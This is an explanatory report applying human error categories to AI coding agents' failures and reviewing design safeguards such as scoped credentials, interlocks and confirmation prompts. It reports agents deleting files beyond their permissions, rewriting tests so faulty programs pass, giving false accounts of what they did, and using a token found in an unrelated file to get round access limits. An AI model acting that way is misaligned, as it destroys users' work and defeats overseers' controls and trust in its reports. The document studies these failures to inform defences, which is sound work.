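Several of the deletions described earlier come from 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and describe agents misusing their access to files. GitHub supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but these counts can't be used to rank the products, because Zhong and colleagues did not know how many people used each one or how often.

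The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the remaining 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To label the causes, they analysed 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed and refined the results.

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105 (a report can have several causes). Even a perfect theory of the model's errors would therefore explain only part of what went wrong.

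Zhong and colleagues also recorded how the agent reacted in the incidents and demonstrated attacks. In the cases where they could tell, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68 per cent of the time. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. The agent recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent of these cases, and gave a false account in 11 per cent.

People often notice a slip as soon as they see its result, because the result differs from what they intended. A mistake is harder to notice because the person's actions went as planned. The 68 per cent figure therefore seems to point to mistakes rather than slips, but the sample exaggerates the difference because users have little reason to report an agent that notices a wrong deletion and restores the file at once. Some of the agents may also have had no result to notice, as in the junction case.

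### Recoding the causes

Reason's scheme also has a class for violations, in which a person knowingly departs from a rule. *OntoPret* (2025), a framework for machines that interpret human behaviour, includes it alongside slips, lapses and mistakes. Agents need this class too, since some of them may disobey knowingly. The table tries to translate Zhong and colleagues' labels into the four human classes:

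| Label | Reports | Example | Possible human class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to archive or rename | Mistake, slip or violation |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only files it had created | Mistake, slip or violation |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiped a drive because of misplaced quotation marks | Slip if it knew the rule, otherwise mistake |
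| Instruction ignored | 38 | Acknowledged an instruction, then did not follow it | Slip, mistake or violation |
| Instruction lost from context | 28 | Broke an instruction after the harness had shortened the history | Lapse |

Only the last label, loss of the instruction, points to a single class, the lapse. It appears on 28 reports, and the label before it appears on 38. Only 56 reports involve an instruction that the agent failed to follow, so ten must carry both labels. That leaves 18 reports where loss of the instruction is the only explanation of this kind. A fairly clear lapse therefore occurred in between 18 and 28 of the 168 reports, or 11 to 17 per cent.

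The details of a case can sometimes rule out a class of error. In a few of the "wrong goal" reports, the agent was supposed to fix a program but changed the tests so that the faulty program passed. Rewriting a test takes several deliberate steps, so a slip is unlikely. The agent either misunderstood the task or knew what the user wanted and did something else.

The agent that deleted files instead of renaming them is harder to classify because the short description of the failure fits two explanations. The agent may have misread the request, or it may have planned to copy each file under a new name and delete the original, then left out the copying, which would be a lapse in the ordinary human sense. One agent that had ignored its instructions said that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. That sounds like capture, but the agent's explanation is weak evidence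 of the cause, as were the confessions after the database deletions.

For most of the 168 reports, the published labels aren't enough to distinguish a slip from a mistake. An investigator who estimated the percentage of slips without the full logs and a chance to rerun the agents would be relying mostly on assumptions.

### Failed runs with a known total

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, avoided the gaps in public reports by studying complete runs. They gave 89 command-line tasks to every combination of seven models and three harnesses, which produced 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run independently. They identified the error that decided the outcome and gave it one cause:

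| Cause of the deciding error | Share of failures | Closest human class |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Mistake, or mode error |
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% | Mistake |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | Slip, lapse or mistake |
| Chose a sound strategy but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% | Slip, or lack of ability |
| Met an external obstacle | 8.8% | None |
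| Misread a tool's output | 4.4% | Mistake |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Mistake |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% | Mistake |
| Other | 0.6% | Unclear |

If every unchecked assumption counts as a mistake, mistakes account for about 67 per cent of the failures. Slips and lapses together account for at most 24 per cent, and probably less, since an agent that ignores a requirement may have misunderstood it. In the experiment on unfamiliar games, wrong beliefs were also much more common than slips among the agents.

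The answer changes if some of the assumptions were about the current state of the system. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong folder and didn't find out until step 23. Each command would have suited the folder the agent believed it was in, so Norman could call this a mode error, and therefore a slip. Another agent made an ordinary mistake when it learned that `sudo`, a program that gives commands extra privileges, was not installed and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. Zhao and colleagues' category includes both kinds of assumption, and they don't report separate counts.

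The sample also leaves out errors that agents corrected. In 71 per cent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, but Zhao and colleagues classified the causes only for failed runs. If agents notice slips more easily than mistakes, as people do, slips would be more common among the corrected errors than in the sample. The models tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are fairly old, so the shares may differ for current models.

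### What the agent taxonomies count

Researchers who build a classification from agents' records usually start from what went wrong for the user or the task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. They found 4,367 such posts, which described 6,623 separate failures, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. The largest categories were continuing without making progress (15.4 per cent), breaking an explicit instruction (13.0 per cent), departing from the expected course of action (11.5 per cent) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3 per cent).

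The category of departing from the expected course comes closest to a slip, at least where the agent had agreed on a plan with the user. But it also covers departures from expectations that nobody had written down. Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task, so their count omits many knowledge-based mistakes.

Reddit posts, like diaries of human slips, are a poor measure of how common each kind of failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and found almost no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many users had experienced it. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. The share of posts about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent between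 January 2025 and June 2026, but agents may have improved or users may have started posting more about other problems.

The source of the records also affects which kinds of failure appear. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The papers had more failures of planning and reasoning, while GitHub had more failures of tools, connections and infrastructure. An engineer who relied only on GitHub could conclude that agents rarely misunderstand their tasks.

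For teams of agents, a common scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it as 14 kinds of failure based on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks. They fall into three groups, which concern the design of the system, poor coordination between agents and the checking of results. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied the labels to 95 failed runs, with an average of 2.9 labels per run:

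| MAST label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Disobeyed the task's specification | 49 |
| Checked the result incompletely or not at all | 44 |
| Checked the result wrongly | 44 |
| Action did not match the reasoning | 43 |
| Repeated steps | 33 |

Of the 95 runs, 43 were labelled as having a mismatch between reasoning and action, which resembles a slip, but most of these failures seem to have begun with a different kind of error. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced each run back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 18 of the 43 runs it was a wrong decision, and in 15 it was a fact or result that the agent had made up. The labels may also overstate how common mismatches were, because inferring agents' decisions from free text greatly exaggerated them in the poker study. A language model assigned all the labels, and nobody had yet compared them with human judgements.

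The same study found that in 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were only simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. In schemes for classifying human slips, this would be a failure to detect an error, which is separate from the error's cause.

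### A test built around exceptions

In *MultiVerse*, Google DeepMind's Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what happens when a task requires a departure from routine. They simulated 35 services, such as email and calendars, and gave agents tasks that used several of them. About half the tasks included extra instructions about how to proceed, such as sending a text message after replying to an email. An attempt succeeded only if the agent reached the right result and followed any extra instructions.

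On these tasks, 30.6 per cent of failed attempts had the right result and an acceptable final message but broke an instruction. This shows that agents can complete a task while missing what was special about it. The figure isn't an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the tasks had added instructions that ran against the agents' default behaviour, and the test included only tasks that a strong model had failed.

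To establish that these errors are captures, researchers would need to run the same tasks without the instructions and check whether the agent's usual behaviour matched the error. Yang and colleagues have most of the material for such a test, because the instructions were written for tasks that a strong model could otherwise solve. The agents most often broke instructions about the content or format of the reply, when to ask questions, and which procedures to follow. Different models had trouble with different kinds of instruction, so a habit found in one model may not predict another's errors.

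### What each kind of scheme leaves out

Agent taxonomies include failures that fall outside the categories of human slips. A person who means to update 15 files might miss one without noticing. An agent can make the same mistake and may also report that it updated all 15. People make false reports too, but psychologists who study slips don't count them as slips. Agents can also continue without progress for far longer than most people would. In one simulated company, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

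Some failures come from the software around the agents rather than from an action an agent chose. In 26 of 58 runs in one public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels usually listed one of the other agents as the cause. An investigator who asked whether that agent had made a slip or a mistake would be looking at the wrong part of the system.

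In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 12 categories from 695 incidents. They argue that human error schemes locate failure in the structure of one person's action, while their own categories also depend on what the people affected could see, stop or undo. This suggests another gap in the slip scheme, which treats two agents that delete the wrong folder for the same reason as the same case, even if only one user can interrupt.

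Agent taxonomies usually lack the information needed to test a theory of slips. They seldom record what the agent does when no exception applies, how closely the wrong action resembled the right one, or whether the error came just after two routines diverged. They also rarely distinguish an instruction that the agent ignored from one that was no longer in its context window. Zhong and colleagues' labels do make this distinction, which made it possible to identify some lapses.

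### Whether AI errors lack a human pattern

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubt that categories of human error will carry over to AI. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), they argue that we can usually guess where people will go wrong. Human errors tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, come in clusters and increase with tiredness or distraction, and the people who make them often know they are out of their depth. Language models seem to make errors at random across subjects, and their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. For example, a model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

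If errors were random in this sense, we could not predict them from familiar routines. But Schneier and Sanders also give examples that fit the slip model. They note that AI models favour answers common in their training data, such as familiar place names, and tend to miss facts in the middle of long documents.

In MultiVerse, each agent attempted every task three times. On average, agents succeeded in 49.2 per cent of attempts, and they succeeded all three times in 32.9 per cent of cases. The second figure would have been about 12 per cent (0.492³) if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 49.2 per cent if each agent either always solved or always failed a given task. The actual figure lies between the two, so success depended heavily on the agent and the task, but chance also mattered.

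Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference more carefully. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into a consistent part, the bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

inconsistent share = variance ÷ error

For coding tasks, they used the automatic tests that the agent's program had to pass. These made-up examples show how the measure works for a single test:

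| How often the agent passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

An agent with a wrong rule should fail in much the same way each time, while one that has the right rule but sometimes slips should fail inconsistently. But these patterns match the human categories only loosely. An agent that guesses also fails inconsistently, and a very strong habit can produce the same error every time, as when the robot arm kept lifting the bowl.

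Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the long attempts were much more inconsistent.

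This partly supports Schneier and Sanders, since many errors do vary from one attempt to the next. But the variation increases with the length of the attempt, so an engineer can predict where errors will be less consistent without predicting exactly what they will be. People also become less reliable over a long task, though probably for a different reason. Hägele and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so the results can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

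The results on model size give mixed support to the prediction about skill. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The inconsistent share of their errors fell on easy questions, and it stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. If inconsistent errors were mostly slips, their share should have risen on the easy questions, which a larger model has mastered. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the fall, because a good model would then be marked wrong on the same questions every time. The largest Qwen3 model tested had only 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the strongest current models.

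Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several ways and combining the answers, though few people would tolerate being questioned this way. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Repetition should therefore help with occasional slips, but not with a habit strong enough to cause the same error every time. It is also much less practical when an agent takes actions, because the first attempt may already have done harm, such as deleting a folder.

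## Designs that make slips harder to commit

If nobody can undo a wrong action, the only good defence is to prevent it. In 1983 Norman turned his classification of slips into design rules, with a different remedy for each kind. Machine designers also use devices that block a wrong step. Several of these remedies work well for people, but some depend on sight, touch or muscle tension, which software agents don't have.

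### A different rule for each kind of slip

O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes Norman's rule for capture errors as avoiding overlapping command sequences. Calvin University's teaching notes, *Safety*, give an example from the text editor vi, where `:w` saves a file and `:wq` saves it and closes the editor. Someone who usually types the longer command may close the editor when they only meant to save. The longer two sequences stay the same, the longer the person has to remember to depart from the usual one. If the fish shop lay in the opposite direction from home, Norman's driver would have to choose that direction on leaving work, with the errand still in mind.

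To make description errors less likely, Calvin University's notes recommend making different things look and behave differently, and keeping dangerous commands away from common ones. A mail program that puts Delete next to Reply breaks the second rule. Norman also recommends consistency, because people carry habits from one system to another.

Mode errors call for better feedback about the state of the system. The same notes list several options:

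- remove the mode altogether;
- show the mode where the person is already looking, which the Caps Lock light on a keyboard fails to do;
- make the person actively hold the mode, as the Shift key does for capital letters;
- give each mode its own commands, so that a command typed in the wrong mode does nothing.

### Forcing functions

A forcing function blocks the next step until the person has met a required condition. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes three kinds:

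| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Makes steps happen in the right order | A car with automatic transmission stays in Park until the driver presses the brake |
| Lock-in | Keeps someone from stopping too early | A program won't close until the user decides what to do with unsaved work |
| Lockout | Keeps someone away from a danger | A gate on the stairs stops people fleeing a fire from running on into the basement |

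Many cash machines use an interlock that holds back the money until the customer takes the card. Customers come for the money, so if they got it first, they might walk away without the card. The interlock puts the step they might forget before the one they came for, so they don't have to rely on memory to take the card.

Forcing functions can also backfire. Operators of trains and other machines often have to hold down a "dead man's switch", which stops the machine if they let go. Norman notes that some tied the switch down or put a weight on it. A lockout can also last too long. Calvin University's notes cite a 2016 study in which a brief pause after people typed a number encouraged them to check it, but a longer one encouraged them to switch tasks.

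### Landing gear and flaps

Researchers had recommended shaped knobs for aircraft controls by 1947, but 30 years later pilots of light aircraft were still raising the landing gear when they meant to raise the flaps. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 63 accidents from 1975 to 1978 in which pilots had retracted the landing gear unintentionally. Typically the aircraft was still rolling along the runway after landing.

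Two models made by Beech, the single-engine Bonanza and the twin-engine Baron, accounted for 37 of the 63 accidents, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980). AOPA Air Safety Foundation's *Safety Review Beechcraft Baron* (1994) reprints a summary of the investigation with the size of each fleet, which makes it possible to calculate rates:

| Aircraft with retractable gear | Active in 1978 | Accidents, 1975–78 | Accidents per 1,000 aircraft |
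|---|---|---|---|
| Bonanza | 9,430 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Other single-engine models | about 22,070 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Baron | 3,441 | 21 | 6.1 |
| Other light twins | about 17,560 | 18 | 1.0 |

The investigators found four design faults in the two cockpits. Some knobs felt too similar, most of the aircraft had the gear and flap controls in non-standard positions, a horizontal bar hid the controls, and most models had no guard over the gear control.

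Only the Bonanzas built before 1963 lacked properly shaped knobs, so the Baron pilots confused controls that felt different. The pilot admitted mixing up the two controls in 17 of the 21 Baron accidents, but in only three of the 18 accidents in other light twins. Seven of those 17 Baron pilots said they were used to the opposite arrangement. Chapanis's rubber wheel may still have helped, but it was evidently not enough when pilots reached by habit for where the flap control would have been in another aircraft. Many of these slips therefore look like capture errors as much as description errors.

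A pilot who had been flying a Bonanza also made the reverse mistake out of habit, raising the wheels of a Cessna 320, whose controls were the other way round. The danger comes from having both arrangements in use, not from either one alone, which supports Norman's rule about consistency.

The rates are per aircraft, not per landing, so heavier use of Barons could explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain much, because in a later comparison Barons flew only about a fifth more hours a year than similar twins. A bigger limitation is that the faults occurred together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

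The NTSB recommended standard positions and a guard or latch for new aircraft, and guards for most older ones. Later accident figures are discouraging, though they don't test the recommendations directly. From 1982 to 1993, problems with raising or lowering the gear still made up 29.4 per cent of the Baron's landing accidents, compared with 6.3 per cent for similar aircraft. These figures include accidents in which pilots forgot to lower the wheels.

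An interlock would have been a stronger defence than a better knob. AAIB's *Beech Baron 95 B55 G-UROP* (2022), a British accident bulletin, describes an optional interlock that keeps the gear down until the aircraft reaches 61 knots and one engine is producing enough power. With it, a pilot who moves the wrong control during the landing roll does no harm once the aircraft has slowed below 61 knots. The aircraft in the bulletin had neither the interlock nor the optional guard.

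### A pedal to prevent mode errors

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, compared two ways of making a mode noticeable. They asked 12 experienced vi users and 12 novices to insert a word at 75 places in a text. The letter keys typed text in one mode and moved the cursor in the other. Every few seconds, a second computer interrupted with a small task, which made it easy to forget the current mode.

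Each participant tried four versions of the editor. In two, they switched modes with keys, and in the other two, they held down a foot pedal while they typed. One version of each kind also turned the whole screen dark pink in typing mode.

Both signals reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect, accounting for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in errors, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the pink screen. The pedal also helped people resume faster after an interruption, while the pink screen made no measurable difference. Experienced users benefited from the pink screen only when they switched modes with keys.

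The benefit came from holding the pedal down rather than from using the foot. Sellen and colleagues tested this on 15 experienced users with another pedal, which people pressed once to start typing and once more to stop. On the stricter of two ways of counting errors, this pedal was no better than the keys, and the pedal that people held down was better than both. The held pedal had a small drawback, as each person pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or too late about once.

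Sellen and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment by Monk in which mode errors fell by a third when each keystroke was accompanied by a sound that depended on the mode. But the sound comes too late to prevent the keystroke that triggers it, whereas someone holding a pedal can feel the mode before they type.

### Connectors that don't fit

For a long time, hospitals used the same connector, the Luer, for tubes that lead to different parts of the body, so a syringe meant for a vein could fit a tube leading to the spine. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* cites a review that found 130 reported misconnections from 1999 to 2019. In 38 of them, a drug meant for a vein went into the epidural space around the spinal cord, and in 36, an epidural drug went into a vein.

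The NRFit standard gives spinal and epidural equipment a connector that does not fit connectors for veins. This should block a wrong connection even when a tired nurse is certain it is right. However, the direct evidence is about other effects. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* examined how often catheters came out and how much force separated the parts, but not how often drugs went to the wrong place. It also notes that doctors reported blocked and disconnected parts after an earlier standard from 2010, so a constraint that prevents one error can introduce other faults.

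Someone who picks up the wrong vial could still inject the drug through a correct spinal connector, as *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* points out. The paper recommends storing the look-alike drugs separately and packaging them more distinctively, which is Norman's remedy for description errors. Replacing old equipment is also slow. According to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, doctors had documented problems with Luer connectors by 1968, but medicine was still far from a full changeover 50 years later.

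### Which remedies an agent can use

| Human remedy | What it relies on | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-shaped knob | Touch | A name that identifies the target |
| Pink screen | Sight and attention | A line of text stating the current mode |
| Pedal held down | Muscle tension, and a mode that ends on release | Access that ends after one action |
| Incompatible connector | Physical fit | A server that refuses the wrong credential |
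| Card before money | A fixed order of steps | A harness that withholds a tool until a check has succeeded |

The knob and the screen only give people information, and so do their counterparts for agents. An agent can read a name or a line of text and still act against it, as the models did when they noticed that a puzzle had been changed and then solved the familiar version. A connector or an interlock makes the wrong action fail, whatever the actor believes or intends. It should stop slips and mistakes equally well, so an engineer doesn't need to know which one the agent was about to make.

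A pedal that must be held down reminds the user of the current mode through muscle tension, and it ends the mode when released. An agent can't feel muscle tension, but it can benefit from a mode that ends by itself. If permission to change the live system expired after a single action, an agent that forgot it had switched modes could not keep making changes under the old permission.

Agents can also get around a constraint, much as operators tie down a switch. The PocketOS agent did so by using a token it found in an unrelated file. Limiting the credentials an agent is given therefore helps only to the extent that the other credentials it can reach are also controlled.

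### Credentials limited to one task or environment

The most direct way to protect a live system is to give the agent a credential that works only on the test system. A deletion aimed at the live system then fails, whether the cause was a habit, a loose description or a false belief. This restriction also follows Norman's rule for capture errors, because work on the live system must begin with a request for a different credential, so the two procedures diverge at the first step instead of the last.

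*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting a coding agent read code and run tests freely, but requiring a check before any step that changes the live system.

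*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much access such limits remove. The study used 600 written tasks from a fictional company and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending an email outside the company. Each permission counts for one, two or three points according to its risk, so an agent with all of them has 31 points of exposure. If a task needs one three-point and one two-point permission, granting only those leaves 5 points and removes 26, or 84 per cent.

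Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4 per cent, but 21 per cent of the test tasks lost at least one permission they required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should keep this below 10 per cent, and this one did not.

The 84.4 per cent also includes permissions that the system removed wrongly, and it measures what an agent could reach rather than what any agent did, so it doesn't show that accidents fell by 84 per cent. The permissions apply to kinds of tool, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when an engineer separates the test system from the live one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such limits, and argues that evaluations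 should count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

### Distinct names for test and live systems

Engineers can give test and live systems names that make the difference clear, such as `customers-test` and `customers-live` instead of `db-1` and `db-2`. This is like giving drugs distinctive packaging. The recommendation is based on Norman's rule, and the evidence for it in agents is indirect. WorldBench found that agents often edit a similarly named file instead of the intended one, but didn't test whether clearer names would prevent this.

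Researchers could run the same tasks with both sets of names and compare the errors. Even if clear names help, they don't block a mistaken command. A stronger safeguard would follow the advice to give each mode its own commands. If the live system had its own delete command, the one for the test system would do nothing there.

### Tools that accept only a checked target

A general command line accepts almost any target, including a home directory. A narrower deletion tool could first work out which folder a name refers to, follow any links inside it, and refuse to delete anything if any of it lies outside the project. This would have stopped the script that followed the Windows junctions, if the agent had been required to use the tool. A similar check could reject a shadow database whose address matches the live database's.

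The closest measured result comes from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 7,400 small tasks for coding agents. It measures 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including changes to unrelated files. In one set of tasks, the researchers moved a file from another project into a folder and asked the agent to remove the file that didn't belong. In the file-management tests with GPT-5, the agent smolagents deleted files without being asked to in 24 per cent of cases, and OpenHands did so in 16.5 per cent.

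Do and colleagues then gave the agents purpose-built tools and written guidelines about common errors. Unwanted behaviour fell by 52 per cent in smolagents and 32 per cent in OpenHands, and the agents completed more tasks. Do and colleagues argue that the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge, so better prompts alone won't solve the problem. These reductions can't confirm that, because the agents received the tools and the guidelines together. The measure of unwanted behaviour also includes faults such as invalid code and failing to read a required file, which a checked target would not prevent.

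### Restating the situation before a step

A harness could print the current folder, the environment and any special limits just before each mutating action. This would help an agent in roughly the way the pink screen helped people. An agent doesn't look away from its prompt as a typist looks away from a screen, but the prompt can contain both old and new information, as when Codex adds a new folder location without removing the old one. Restating the current information before the action would make clear which version applies.

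In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related measure, telling the agent what it is allowed to do. In one task, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted the passwords. Each task came in two versions, identical except that only one stated the agent's permissions.

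Claude Code never went beyond its permissions in the paired tasks when they began with a statement of those permissions, but it did so in 17.1 per cent of them when the statement was removed. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model compared across several harnesses. This is good evidence that stating the limits helps. However, the statement appeared at the start of short tasks and described permissions rather than the current state, so the results don't show whether a reminder at step 200 would work as well.

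The harness mattered at least as much as the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the harness.

Engineers could test a late reminder by copying a run just before an action that changes something, then reminding the agent of the current state in only one copy. The reminder should help most when the agent has misread its situation, as when it ran `rm -rf *` in the wrong folder. It may do little against a habit as strong as the robot arm's habit of reaching for a nearby bottle.

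## Confirmation prompts, independent checks and undo

No design blocks every wrong action, so a person or a program also has to detect errors, preferably before they do lasting damage. Software often shows an "Are you sure?" prompt, but people soon learn to answer yes without thinking. A separate program can check the action instead, or the system can make the action reversible.

### How people notice their slips

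Norman proposed that people have many monitors, each comparing the intention with the act at a different level of detail. In speech, one would check pronunciation, another word choice and another meaning.

Monitoring can miss an error unless it checks the level at which the error occurred. In one of Norman's cases, a driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked them to adjust the window. When the confused passenger asked what to do, the driver repeated the request several times. Norman suggests that the driver was only checking that the word "window" came out properly, which it did.

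Sellen, who also ran the foot-pedal experiment, collected nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes in a diary study. *Detection of Everyday Errors* sorts the ways people noticed them into three broad groups:

- **The action:** the person notices that the step itself is wrong. Someone in Norman's collection stopped just before pouring tea into an opened tomato can that stood next to the teacup.
- **The outcome:** the person notices an unexpected result, such as orange juice in the coffee mug.
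- **A limit:** something stops the person from going on, as when they try the wrong key and it won't turn.

An agent's errors can be detected in the same three ways. A program can inspect a tool call before it runs, the agent can look at the files afterwards, or a server can refuse the credential. Checking the outcome is often easiest, but it comes too late if nobody can reverse the action.

### Why people confirm the wrong action

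A confirmation prompt gives people a chance to notice an error before the action takes effect. But someone who deletes files several times a day and always clicks "yes" will soon click it out of habit, as the last step of the deletion routine.

A person who has selected the wrong file will probably confirm that too, because they do want to delete something. The question "Delete?" draws their attention to the action they intended rather than the file they selected by mistake. The driver who said "window" had the same problem. A prompt should therefore work better if people have to supply the detail that could be wrong.

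### Confirming a patient's identity

A hospital trial compared these two kinds of prompt. Doctors sometimes order drugs and tests in the wrong patient's electronic record. To count these errors, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that someone cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 events they checked, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. By this method, four hospitals had about 5,200 such orders in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

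Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 providers to one of two checks or to none, and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions:

| Check before ordering | Odds of a cancelled and reordered order, relative to no check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click once to confirm the patient's name, gender and age | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

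The click reduced the odds by 16 per cent and typing reduced them by 40 per cent. This is strong evidence that typing works better, because the trial was large and randomized. It is weaker evidence about why, because typing the details took an extra 6.6 seconds, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), and some of the benefit may have come from the pause. The measure also excludes any wrong order that nobody noticed within ten minutes.

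A study by Green and colleagues suggests that a pause helps. Doctors in five emergency departments had to confirm the patient's identity in a box that they could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent at first and were still 25 per cent below the original rate two years later, The Hospitalist reports. The study had no separate control group, but the result is evidence that people don't always learn to ignore a prompt completely.

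The pause took a lot of doctors' time, though. NEJM Journal Watch reports that errors fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders and that preventing each error took 1.5 hours, or a little over three seconds on each of about 1,700 orders.

Some remedies don't interrupt anyone. Columbia University describes a newborn ward that replaced names like "Babygirl Jackson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson", using the mother's first name. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent. This result supports the advice to give test and live systems distinct names, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one ward.

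US guidance once advised hospitals to let doctors open only one patient's record at a time. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that they removed this advice after a randomized trial and several other studies found no benefit. Some doctors had got around the limit by using a colleague's login. The new guidance instead recommends showing a photograph of the patient, which two large non-randomized studies linked to fewer errors.

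### Approving an agent's requests

People who supervise agents face far more prompts than these doctors did. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

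A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. If 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 per cent of them. A better test is whether users reject the commands they should.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid software testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

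The decline fits approval fatigue, but most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other software, or not cared much about a test environment that contained none of their own work. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing the prompts.

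Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan describes the work at about the same level of detail as the user's own intention, so the user can compare the two. A command is harder to judge. As Zhong and colleagues point out, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Still, rejecting a plan may often mean only that the user wants a change, so rejection rates aren't a pure measure of attention.

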